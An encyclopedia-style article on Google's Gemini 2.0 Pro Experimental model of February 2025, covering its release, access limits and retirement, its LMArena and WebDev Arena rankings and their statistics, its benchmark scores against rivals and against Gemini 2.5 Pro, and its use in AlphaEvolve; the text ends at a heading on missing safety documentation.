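# Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Google's preview model of February 2025

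## Release, replacement and shutdown

Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental ("2.0 Pro") is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write answers, essays and computer code on request. Google opened it to users on 5 February 2025. Gemini is Google's family of such models and also the name of its chat app. Google calls the fast, cheap models Flash and the most capable ones Pro, so 2.0 Pro was the top model of the second generation. It led the text ranking on LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. Google replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro after 48 days. Google never released a finished version of 2.0 Pro or a model card, the document in which a company describes how it built and tested a model, the model's limits and its safety results.

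A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. For Gemini, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Apidog's *All Model*, a copy of Google's models page. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the question, any accompanying documents and the conversation so far. 2.0 Pro's window of 2 million tokens could hold at least 1.2 million English words. Unlike 2.0 Pro, its successor was a thinking model, which is a model that has learned to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

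### What "experimental" meant

Google releases its models at three stages: experimental, preview and stable. A stable model usually does not change, and in 2025 Google advised most production apps (software with real customers) to use one. A model becomes generally available when it reaches the stable stage. A preview model might not suit production and had tighter usage limits, but Google might already charge for it. An experimental model was less settled than a preview model.

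Google said in its documentation of about March 2025 that it released experimental models to gather feedback and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", among other reasons. All users of the Gemini API, the channel through which a programmer's own software sends requests to a model, could try them. Google ruled out production use and warned that "An experimental model can be swapped for another without prior notice" and that "We don't guarantee that an experimental model will become a stable model". It had published the same wording by November 2024, before it released 2.0 Pro, so anyone who built on the model had fair warning.

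In practice, the labels overlapped. The same documentation described experimental models as "available in Preview", and the menu on Google's developer site tagged them "Preview". Google's release notes for the Gemini API called 2.0 Pro "an experimental public preview version". Billing is probably a more useful way to tell the stages apart, since previews could have a price and 2.0 Pro never did. Google has since set firmer terms for previews. By 2026 it was telling developers that they may use preview models in production, with at least two weeks' notice before deprecation, while experimental models still carried no such assurance.

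### From gemini-exp-1206 to the launch

Before the February release, Google put out three experimental models named by date: gemini-exp-1114 and gemini-exp-1121 in November 2024, and gemini-exp-1206 on 6 December. According to Google's *Release updates*, subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of the chat app, got gemini-exp-1206 on 17 December under the name 2.0 Experimental Advanced. Many people assumed it was an early 2.0 Pro, and Google's documentation later confirmed this by listing its base model as Gemini 2.0 Pro, as it did for the February release.

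The name 2.0 Pro became public a few days early. On 30 January 2025 Google made 2.0 Flash the default model in the Gemini app, and the release note for that change also announced 2.0 Pro Experimental for subscribers. Droid Life's *Gemini App Now Defaults to Gemini 2.0 Flash* reprinted the note in full and treated the model as available. But the model never appeared in the app's menu, and Google soon revised the note, changing its date from 28 to 30 January and cutting the announcement, as Li (2025) reported in *‘Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental’ mentioned, but is not here yet*. Li guessed that Google had posted an earlier draft by mistake. The note Google published on 5 February supports this, since it describes the model in the same words as the withdrawn one, including "quantum algorithms" among the suggested uses.

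At launch, Google called 2.0 Pro "our best model yet for coding performance and complex prompts" and claimed that it understood and reasoned about world knowledge better than any earlier Google model. The table of test scores in the launch post compared 2.0 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could not tell from the announcement alone how it compared with models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

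On the same day, Google made 2.0 Flash generally available and released the new, cheaper 2.0 Flash-Lite in public preview. 2.0 Pro was the strongest of the three models but also the least finished, and a company that wanted to put Gemini 2.0 into a product that week had to choose Flash.

### Who could use it, and how much

Developers could use 2.0 Pro in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models, and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. In the Gemini chat app, it was available only to Gemini Advanced subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month. The app's context window stayed at 1 million tokens, half the API's, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app adding 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental*. Google warned subscribers that the model could not access real-time information and would not work with some of the app's features.

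That last warning seems at odds with the launch post, which listed "the ability to call tools like Google Search and code execution" among the model's strengths. Even developers did not get Search as a tool in 2.0 Pro until 28 February, 23 days after the launch, according to Google's API release notes. Without Search, a model can draw only on its training data and whatever the user supplies.

*Gemini 2.0 Pro exp 02 05*, a listing by the software vendor Future AGI, gives the exact limits as 2,097,152 tokens of input and 8,192 tokens of output. The input figure matches Google's rounded figure of 2 million. These limits equal more than a million words of input and perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 words of output.

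Google emphasized the 2-million-token context window of Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, but it had already offered a window of that size with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the previous generation's top model. The earlier window was available to a waiting list from 14 May 2024 and to everyone from 27 June 2024.

Google's *Rate limits* page allowed free users two requests a minute, 50 requests a day and 1 million tokens a minute. Developers with a billing account got five requests a minute and no stated daily cap, but the same token limit. Exceeding any one limit triggered an error, so under the published limits a single request that filled the model's 2-million-token context window would have failed. Google did say that actual capacity might vary, so the limits may have been less strict in practice.

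It may also have been stricter. In the Google forum thread *Gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05 429*, a developer called hclscut reported quota errors whenever a prompt exceeded roughly 128,000 characters. That is about 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of the context window. It is also the per-minute limit that Google listed for free users of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the system may have been applying the wrong limit. This is only one person's report, though. The reply asked which tier the developer was on, suggested that the prompts might be hitting the rate limit, and linked to the current limits.

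Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental had no price because Google offered it only for free. Google's launch-day post for developers, *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), gave prices only for Flash and Flash-Lite. The programmer Simon Willison also listed those prices that day in *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone* (Willison, 2025), and described 2.0 Pro as "a free preview". A developer who asked about the missing price in the forum thread *Clarification on Gemini 2.0 Pro API Pricing and Rate Limits* was told that experimental models were free only, even for people on a paid plan. A paid plan did raise the limit from two requests a minute to five, but that was still too few to run a busy service. The paid limit for 2.0 Flash was 2,000.

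### What Google changed in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the weeks after the launch, Google built its new app features on other models. Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, moved to 2.0 Flash Thinking on 13 March, and Canvas, a shared space for editing documents and code, launched on 18 March with 2.0 Flash. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, attributed the improvement to "a significantly enhanced base model with improved post-training". A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, in which the program learns to predict text. Later rounds, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) also announced that Google would build thinking directly into all its models from then on.

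The clearest difference in design is that 2.5 Pro has thinking built in. In the 2.0 generation, thinking came as a separate product, 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google had built on the smaller and faster Flash line. A user with a hard mathematics problem had to choose between 2.0 Pro, which was more capable but answered straight away, and Flash Thinking, which was lighter but reasoned first. 2.5 Pro combined the two, and its thinking mode was on by default in the API.

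Google changed the base model, the post-training and the way of answering all at once, and Kavukcuoglu did not separate their effects, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each change contributed. A gap between 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro on a reasoning test therefore can't be attributed to thinking alone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a higher output limit, which Google Cloud listed as 65,536 tokens, eight times that of 2.0 Pro. Its context window was smaller, at 1 million tokens, with "2 million coming soon" in brackets. The larger window does not seem to have been released. In July 2026, more than a year after 2.5 Pro reached general availability, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page still listed an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, of February 2026, also had a 1-million-token window, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a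 2-million-token window, on 29 September 2025.

Unlike 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved beyond the experimental stage. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Exp)* reported that free users of the app could try it from 29 March, four days after its debut; 2.0 Pro had been available there only to subscribers. A paid preview version followed on 4 April, and the stable version on 17 June, 84 days after the experimental release.

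### When 2.0 Pro stopped working

Google quietly removed 2.0 Pro from the Gemini app. By 8 May 2025, it was missing from the model menu shown in 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025). Its end in the API is harder to date because Google can keep an old model code in place and send its requests to a newer model.

Google had earlier redirected calls for the model's forerunner, gemini-exp-1206, to 2.0 Pro Experimental. A developer with the username Amit_Tzah noticed that both model names returned identical answers at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A reply on Google's forum confirmed the redirect. Some users preferred 1206 and were getting 2.0 Pro without having asked for it.

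It is unclear whether Google then did the same to 2.0 Pro. The copy of Google's models page on Apidog, which seems to date from late April 2025, lists gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05 among previous experimental models and names a preview of 2.5 Pro as its replacement, but it does not show what happened to developers who did not switch.

Some evidence suggests that the short code, gemini-2.0-pro-exp, was redirected to a later model. According to Google's documentation, a code without a date always led to the newest experimental version. LLM Pricing Table's *Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental* (2025), a third-party listing dated 16 April, describes the short code as the 25 March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. The listing is unreliable, though, because it also gives prices for a model that had none. In the forum thread *Can't use gemini 2.5 pro exp model*, a user reported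 the reverse, that requests for 2.5 Pro were going to 2.0 Pro. The user's evidence was Google's quota page, so the two models may simply have shared a quota.

It is less clear whether Google redirected the dated code. The developer tajkiatoma used it through the API until 13 May 2025, then could no longer access it there or in AI Studio, and asked in *Cannot access `gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05`* whether it would return. The reply was that 2.5 Pro had replaced it. A redirect should have kept the calls working, so there was probably none after that date, at least for this account. There may have been one earlier. Google's release notes mention no redirect for 2.0 Pro, but they don't mention the one for gemini-exp-1206 either.

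On 4 November 2025 Google gave notice that it would shut down both of the model's codes, short and dated, on 9 December. The model had been out of reach since May, and its inclusion in the notice doesn't show that it was still running, because the same notice covers gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a code that Google had been pointing at newer versions for months. Google's entry for 9 December names only two other models, both for live audio and video. LLM Reference's *Gemini 2.0 Pro (Experimental 02-05)*, an outside catalogue, gives that day as the retirement date, perhaps based on the notice. The latest working call that any user reported was tajkiatoma's, on or about 13 May, 97 days after the launch, and even that one may have reached 2.5 Pro under the old name.

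## How users' blind votes ranked it

On launch day Google compared 2.0 Pro only with other Google models, so the first ranking against rivals came from LMArena. A user of the site types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models picked at random, and then votes for one answer, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. Willison (2025) described the site as "the go-to place for vibes-based evaluation" of language models, which seems fair, since voters need no expertise and nobody checks whether the winning answer was right.

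WebDev Arena, which LMArena launched in December 2024, works the same way for web applications. A user asks for an application, such as a chess game, two models each write one, and the user tries both before voting.

### From votes to scores

Raw win rates would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model one score and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together. The predicted result of any pairing then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

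P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. Chess's Elo ratings use the same curve, and many people call Arena scores Elo scores. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *WebDev Arena* that the two differ because a chess player's skill may change over time, while a language model stays the same.

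Only the gaps between scores in the same ranking are meaningful, so a score of 1380 for text can't be compared with one of 1100 for web apps. LMArena also publishes a margin of error for each score, and models whose margins overlap can share a rank.

### Thirteen days in first place

LMArena announced on 5 February 2025 that 2.0 Pro ranked first in all categories, with 2.0 Flash third and Flash-Lite in the top ten, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind's Gemini-2.0 Family Dominates Arena Rankings* (2025). The newsletter Superhuman AI wrote in *Gemini 2.0 Pro is here* (2025) that Google's new flagship "sweeps the competition".

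Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental tied for first place on LMArena with another Google model, 2.0 Flash Thinking, according to the LMArena posts that a prediction market user listed in *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* to settle a bet. Google had held first place since 6 December, initially with gemini-exp-1206. Flash Thinking tied that model on 22 January, after an update that raised its score by 17 points according to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* (2025), and led alone by 3 February.

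Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, overtook both Google models on 18 February. Singh (2025), in *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*, reports a score of 1402 from 7,829 votes for Grok-3, with Flash Thinking second at 1385. Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* also named a Flash model, not 2.0 Pro, as the leader it overtook. So 2.0 Pro probably scored slightly lower than Flash Thinking, with which it had shared first place.

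The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), Google's paper on its smaller open models, reprints the text ranking from about 8 March. Grok-3 led with 1412, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 1411. 2.0 Pro scored 1380, with a margin of error from 1374 to 1385, and shared third place with Flash Thinking (1384) and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o (1377). Since Grok-3's arrival, Flash Thinking had lost one point and ChatGPT-4o's score had not changed, so 2.0 Pro's score in February was probably also close to 1380.

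These gaps are small. Grok-3 leads 2.0 Pro by 32 points, so it is expected to win 55% of the votes between them. A person using both for an afternoon might not notice the difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a bigger jump, entering the ranking on 25 March close to 40 points ahead of the next model, as Buntz (2025) reported in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*. A slightly later count in *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gave it 1437, against 1406 for a new version of GPT-4o and 1402 for Grok-3. Its score was 57 points above 2.0 Pro's in early March, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the votes between the two Google models. The comparison is rough, because scores change as new models and votes come in.

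### Tenth place for web apps

2.0 Pro did much worse in WebDev Arena. Vichare and colleagues list it 10th of 25 entries, with a score of 1101.89. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 1362.94, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second with 1245.85. Their analysis is undated, but it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it probably dates from the month between the two models' releases.

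Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 261 points higher than 2.0 Pro. For that gap, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−261/400)), or about 82%. Of every 100 users who preferred one of the two apps, about 82 should therefore have picked Claude's.

The same two models are in the opposite order in the text ranking. The table shows the formula's results for four rivals that appear in both rankings. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and o3-mini-high is a small OpenAI reasoning model set to reason for longer.

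| Rival | Its text score | Text votes 2.0 Pro should win | Its WebDev score | WebDev votes 2.0 Pro should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1309 | 60% | 1363 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1363 | 52% | 1205 | 36% |
| o3-mini-high | 1329 | 57% | 1146 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1384 | 49% | 1034 | 60% |

2.0 Pro is favored to beat all three outside rivals on text but expected to lose to them on WebDev, with the sharpest reversal against Claude. This seems odd because "all categories" on LMArena included coding. One likely reason is that text voters mostly read an answer, while WebDev voters click on buttons and see whether they work. Looks also count in a web app, and correct code can still produce an ugly page.

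Google claimed only that 2.0 Pro was its own best model yet for coding, and the votes mostly support that. It finished 80 points above gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1022.30, so it should have won about 61% of their contests. The only Google entry above it was Flash Thinking, which scored 7 points higher under looser formatting rules.

Google already trailed in WebDev Arena before 2.0 Pro came out. In an early ranking that Willison reproduced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 1212.96, and gemini-exp-1206 was a distant second with 1016.74. Claude's lead was well known by the week of 2.0 Pro's release, when AI News' *Gemini 2.0 Flash GA, with new Flash Lite, 2.0 Pro* (2025) summarized Reddit threads in which users pointed to it.

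In May 2025, Google announced in *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a new version of 2.5 Pro led WebDev Arena, 147 points above the previous one. A June update gained another 35 points and reached 1443, according to *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains*. Subtracting both gains gives the first 2.5 Pro a score of roughly 1260. That would put it well above 2.0 Pro but about 100 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even the model that replaced 2.0 Pro probably did not lead for web apps at first.

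### How far the web app votes can be trusted

WebDev Arena made most models submit their work in a fixed format, with separate fields for the plan, the title, any extra software packages, the file path and the code. This made the apps easier to run automatically, but it seems to have made them worse.

Vichare and colleagues tested four models with and without the form, and all four scored higher without it. The three OpenAI models scored between 13 and 24 points higher, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 89 points higher, at 1126 instead of 1037. The Gemini scores come from only 405 votes without the form and 1,064 with it, but their margins of error are far apart, so the effect is very likely real. The evidence is weaker for two of the OpenAI models, whose margins overlap.

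The list has no separate entry for 2.0 Pro without the format. If it had gained the same 89 points, it would have scored about 1191 and placed fourth, behind DeepSeek-R1 and both Claude Sonnets and 172 points below the leader. The format may therefore explain why 2.0 Pro placed tenth rather than fourth, but it can't explain why Claude won.

The form also affects the rank because six of the 25 entries are models running without it, and some models appear twice. Excluding those six entries, 2.0 Pro ranks sixth of 19.

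Many votes came from the same few requests because users clicked on sample prompts on the site's front page. The most popular, a clone of the code editors VS Code and Cursor, came up 4,189 times, and a copy of WhatsApp 3,385 times. A model that was good at those could gain a lot. Vichare and colleagues removed the repeats, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, and recalculated the scores. 2.0 Pro fell to 1078.59 but stayed tenth, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 1311.40. The predicted share for Claude dropped only from 82% to 79%, so the sample prompts made little difference here.

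The narrowness of the task is a more serious problem. Every app had to use React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and fit in a single file. Real software usually has many files, and much of it has no user interface. The requests were also short, with a median length of 11 tokens. The votes barely tested 2.0 Pro's most unusual feature, its 2-million-token context window. A developer who wanted a model to read a large existing codebase would have learned little from its tenth place.

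### How far the text votes can be trusted

Voters on the text ranking may favor a long answer with headings and bullet points over a short one that is just as good, because the long one looks more thorough. LMArena's "style control" version of the ranking estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. The Decoder reported that style control was the one area where Flash Thinking still needed to improve, which suggests that its presentation had won it some votes. LMArena mentioned no such weakness for 2.0 Pro, though its claim about "all categories" may not have covered the adjusted ranking.

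The votes were not always blind either, because some users ask a model for its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its filter for such conversations in July 2025, and the filter caught just under 4% of all votes. In the same update, Arena limited the weight of heavily repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of votes. In September it began to discard votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. These changes came after 2.0 Pro's time at the top, so its published scores don't include them.

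The most serious criticism came from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities. It argued that LMArena let a few large companies privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the score they chose. It found that Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of many is usually a lucky one. The paper also estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open models together had received 29.7%. A company with more data can learn more about what voters like. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it sells models that compete with Google's, but that doesn't affect the statistical problem with choosing the best of many scores.

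LMArena replied that it invited every company to submit more models, and that one company's choice to run more tests did not make the site unfair to another. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism, but a weaker one to the problem of luck, because testing many variants raises a company's best score by chance even when every company is allowed to do it.

Google must have tested 2.0 Pro in this way, because a model can't be ranked on its launch day without earlier votes. It is unclear how many other variants Google tested. If it had tested ten equally good ones, each with a margin of error like Grok-3's of about 6 or 7 points, luck alone would have raised the top scorer's result by about 5 points on average. Five points is enough to turn a narrow second place into a tie for first, but far too little to lift a mediocre model to the top. Testing many variants can also help a company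 find one that voters really prefer, and that gain would last.

Arena has since partly accepted the point. From September 2025, it marked the score of any model it had first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes came in after the public release. 2.0 Pro never had that label, but users also kept voting on it after its release. In early March, after a month in public, it was still level with Flash Thinking, so its first place in February was probably not just luck.

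## How it scored on fixed tests

A fixed test asks every model the same questions and scores the answers by the same rule, so a likeable style has little effect on the score. Google published a table of such scores at launch, but only for its own models. DataLearnerAI's *Google发布Gemini 2.0 Pro* (2025), a Chinese report on the release, copied many of the figures.

| Test | What it asks for | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.0 Pro |
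|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers to graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 59.1% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short facts, from memory | 24.9% | 29.9% | 44.3% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers that stick to a supplied document | 80.0% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| MATH | Solutions to school competition problems | 86.5% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| HiddenMath | Solutions to similar problems that Google keeps private | 52.0% | 63.5% | 65.2% |
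| MRCR, 1 million tokens | One particular passage from a very long conversation | 82.6% | 70.5% | 74.7% |

2.0 Flash beat 2.0 Pro on FACTS Grounding, and 1.5 Pro beat it on MRCR by almost 8 points, although DataLearnerAI wrote that 2.0 Pro was the strongest model on every test. On the other tests, 2.0 Pro's lead over 2.0 Flash was usually small, at 0.9 points on MATH and between 0.8 and 1.6 points on tests of images, speech translation and video. It led by 4.6 points on GPQA Diamond, or about nine of the 198 questions.

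The big exception is SimpleQA, where 2.0 Pro scored more than 14 points higher than Flash. Larger models tend to store more facts, so 2.0 Pro was probably much larger. Google did not disclose the size of either model, but it allowed free users 1,500 requests a day to Flash and only 50 to 2.0 Pro. DataLearnerAI took this as a sign that 2.0 Pro cost far more to run.

### Long documents

Google said the 2-million-token context window let 2.0 Pro "comprehensively analyze and understand vast amounts of information". The MRCR score is the best check on that claim in Google's table. In this test, a model reads a long conversation with several very similar requests and replies, then must reproduce one particular reply.

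1.5 Pro had a window of the same size and scored 82.6%, against 74.7% for 2.0 Pro. So the new model was worse at finding information in long text, at least on this task. Developers with very long documents had a decent reason to stay with 1.5 Pro, which was also a finished product. The test stopped at 1 million tokens, so it didn't cover the second half of the window.

Scores also fell for the other 2.0 models. 2.0 Flash scored 70.5%, slightly below 1.5 Flash's 71.9%, and Flash-Lite scored only 58.0%. So the cause was probably something the whole generation shared.

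Fiction.liveBench is a test from the story-writing site Fiction.live. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, and a model has to work out what the characters know, the order of events and what the author only implied. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Pro* lists a score of 42% for 2.0 Pro, against 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and 83% for o1, the thinking model that OpenAI released in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)* lists 61% for 2.0 Flash.

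Those percentages correspond to 15 right answers out of 36 for 2.0 Pro, 22 for Flash, 25 for R1 and 30 for o1. Luck could explain part of the seven-question gap between the two Google models, but it could hardly explain the gap between 2.0 Pro and o1. 2.0 Pro's context window was also large enough for the stories. R1 can take in only about 128,000 tokens, so any story it could read would have filled at most a sixteenth of 2.0 Pro's window.

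### Coding, science and general tests

LiveBench tests mathematics, coding, reasoning, language and other skills, and its makers keep replacing the questions so that models can't have learned the answers in training. Notebookcheck's *Google has unveiled its most powerful Gemini 2.0 Pro AI* reported five days after the launch that 2.0 Pro scored 65.13, against 71.57 for DeepSeek-R1 and 75.88 for o3-mini on its high setting. Notebookcheck also noted the contrast with LMArena, where users' votes had just put the model in joint first place.

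The coding results were weaker still. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental (Feb '25)* that 2.0 Pro solved 34.7% of LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems from programming contests.

Aider Polyglot, a test from the maker of the coding tool Aider, is closer to a programmer's daily work. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets 225 hard exercises in six programming languages and has to edit the files it is given. If its code fails the automatic checks, it gets the error messages and one more try. 2.0 Pro passed 36%, or about 80 exercises, while R1 passed 57% and o1 62%. Later that month Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.9% with thinking switched on, according to Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. These scores are more consistent with 2.0 Pro's tenth place in WebDev Arena than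 with its lead on LMArena.

On GPQA Diamond, 2.0 Pro scored 64.7% in Google's test, 62.2% in Artificial Analysis's and 66% in Epoch AI's. Testers word their prompts differently, and a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models means little, especially if the scores come from different testers. But o1 scored 77% in Epoch's test, and an 11-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

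2.0 Pro scored 78% on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, close to o1's 80%. Broad knowledge helps on this test, as it does on SimpleQA.

### Epoch's combined index

No single test settles how capable a model is, and few models have taken all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each test, which can be written as:

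expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. LMArena's formula has the same form, with a rival model in place of the test. Epoch estimates all the values together, using models with results on several tests to work out which tests are harder. A model needs at least four results to get a score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch leaves out vote-based rankings such as WebDev Arena.

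Epoch AI scores 2.0 Pro at 135, the same as the cheaper 2.0 Flash and below DeepSeek-R1 (139) and o1 (141). The tie suggests that most users lost little by choosing Flash, though the two may not have been equally good, since the scores are uncertain by a few points and the models did not take exactly the same tests.

Epoch AI ranked 2.0 Pro 4th of the 93 models it tracked when it came out. That rank is fragile, because a small revision to the data can move a model several places when many models score within a point or two of each other. Epoch lists 2.0 Flash with the same date and the same rounded score as 2.0 Pro, but ranks it 11th of 111 at release, apparently from a different version of the data. 2.0 Pro now ranks 147th of 248, tied with four others, and the best model scores 173.

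Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper in which Epoch AI developed the index's method, though Epoch owns and runs the index independently. The index puts Google's flagship model level with its budget model, so the score shows no obvious sign of favoritism.

### Why thinking models did better

R1, o1 and o3-mini are all thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token it writes, so a model that answers immediately can't work much out first. A thinking model can try a second approach and catch its own mistakes. According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, Google trained Flash Thinking and later 2.5 Pro to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

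Like most models, 2.0 Pro could also write out its reasoning when asked. But Google had not trained it to do so at length, and its low output limit left little room for it.

This kind of reasoning helps most with problems that take several steps, where one mistake can make the answer wrong, as in mathematics and programming. On the hardest level of the MATH test, Epoch AI lists 83% for 2.0 Pro, 93% for R1 and 95% for o1. Reasoning helps much less with recalling facts. In a table Google DeepMind published in June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19.3% on SimpleQA and an updated R1 scored 27.8%. Both are newer thinking models, but they scored well below 2.0 Pro's 44.3%.

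2.0 Pro compared well with other models that answered directly. DeepSeek updated V3, its main model without built-in thinking, on 24 March 2025, and Epoch AI gives the update 67% on LiveBench and 136 on the index, only slightly more than 2.0 Pro. Models with built-in thinking did not always score well. Flash Thinking passed 18% of the Aider exercises, half as many as 2.0 Pro, probably because the smaller model it was built on was weaker at code.

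Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first thinking models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without thinking. At the slower rate, o1's 6-point lead over 2.0 Pro amounts to a year of progress.

### The same tests with 2.5 Pro

Google's next model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better. The table pairs results from the same tester or public leaderboard. Dataconomy's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Mar' 25)* reprints the Artificial Analysis scores for the March version but omits the decimal points, so 77.8% appears as 778%. The May scores are in Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)*, and Google reported the June score itself.

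| Test | 2.0 Pro | 2.5 Pro | Version of 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 34.7% | 77.8% | March |
| Aider Polyglot | 36% | 77% | May |
| Fiction.liveBench | 42% | 67% | May |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.2% | 83.6% | March |
| MATH, hardest level | 83% | 96% | May |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.2% | 17.1% | March |
| SimpleQA | 44.3% | 54.0% | June |

(Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions that its makers wrote to be too hard for the models of 2024.)

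From 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro, scores on the two coding tests rose by more than 40 points, while the SimpleQA score rose by less than 10. This is roughly the pattern to expect if thinking caused much of the improvement, although 2.5 Pro also had a better base model. The MATH score could have risen by at most 17 points, since 2.0 Pro already scored 83%.

Epoch AI gives the May version of 2.5 Pro only 67% on GPQA Diamond, one point above 2.0 Pro, although its *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* lists 84% for the March version and 85% for the June version. Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) found that the May update did worse on some tests, but a 17-point fall followed by a full recovery a month later looks more like a faulty test run.

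The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144 on Epoch's index, 9 points more than 2.0 Pro. Non-thinking models would have needed about 18 months to gain that much at their usual pace, but Google released 2.5 Pro 48 days after 2.0 Pro.

MRCR scores can't be compared this way because Google switched to a harder version with eight similar passages to tell apart. Google DeepMind reported that the June version of 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% on this test for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens but only 16.4% at one million, so very long inputs evidently remained difficult for the successor too.

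### A use in research

Google DeepMind used 2.0 Pro in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version and stores the results in a database. Later prompts include some of the stored programs, so new proposals can build on earlier ones.

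AlphaEvolve used 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro together. Flash answered faster, so it produced more ideas in the same time, while Pro supplied "occasional, higher-quality suggestions" that could move the search forward. Novikov and colleagues found that the system did better as the models inside it improved, so the stronger model was probably worth using despite being slower.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that needs 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 49. No method of this general kind had beaten 49 in the 56 years before AlphaEvolve's, which also works for complex numbers. Programs can split a large matrix into 4×4 blocks and apply the method repeatedly,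 so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

A model with middling test scores could contribute to this because AlphaEvolve checks every suggestion automatically. It could draw on thousands of suggestions and discard the bad ones, so the model only needed to produce a good one occasionally. On most of the fixed tests, 2.0 Pro had one attempt at each question, and on Aider it had two.

At least one of AlphaEvolve's results predates 2.0 Pro, though. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and that by May 2025 the rule had been running in Google's data centers for over a year. 2.0 Pro was then only three months old, so an earlier model must have helped to find the rule.

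## The missing safety documentation

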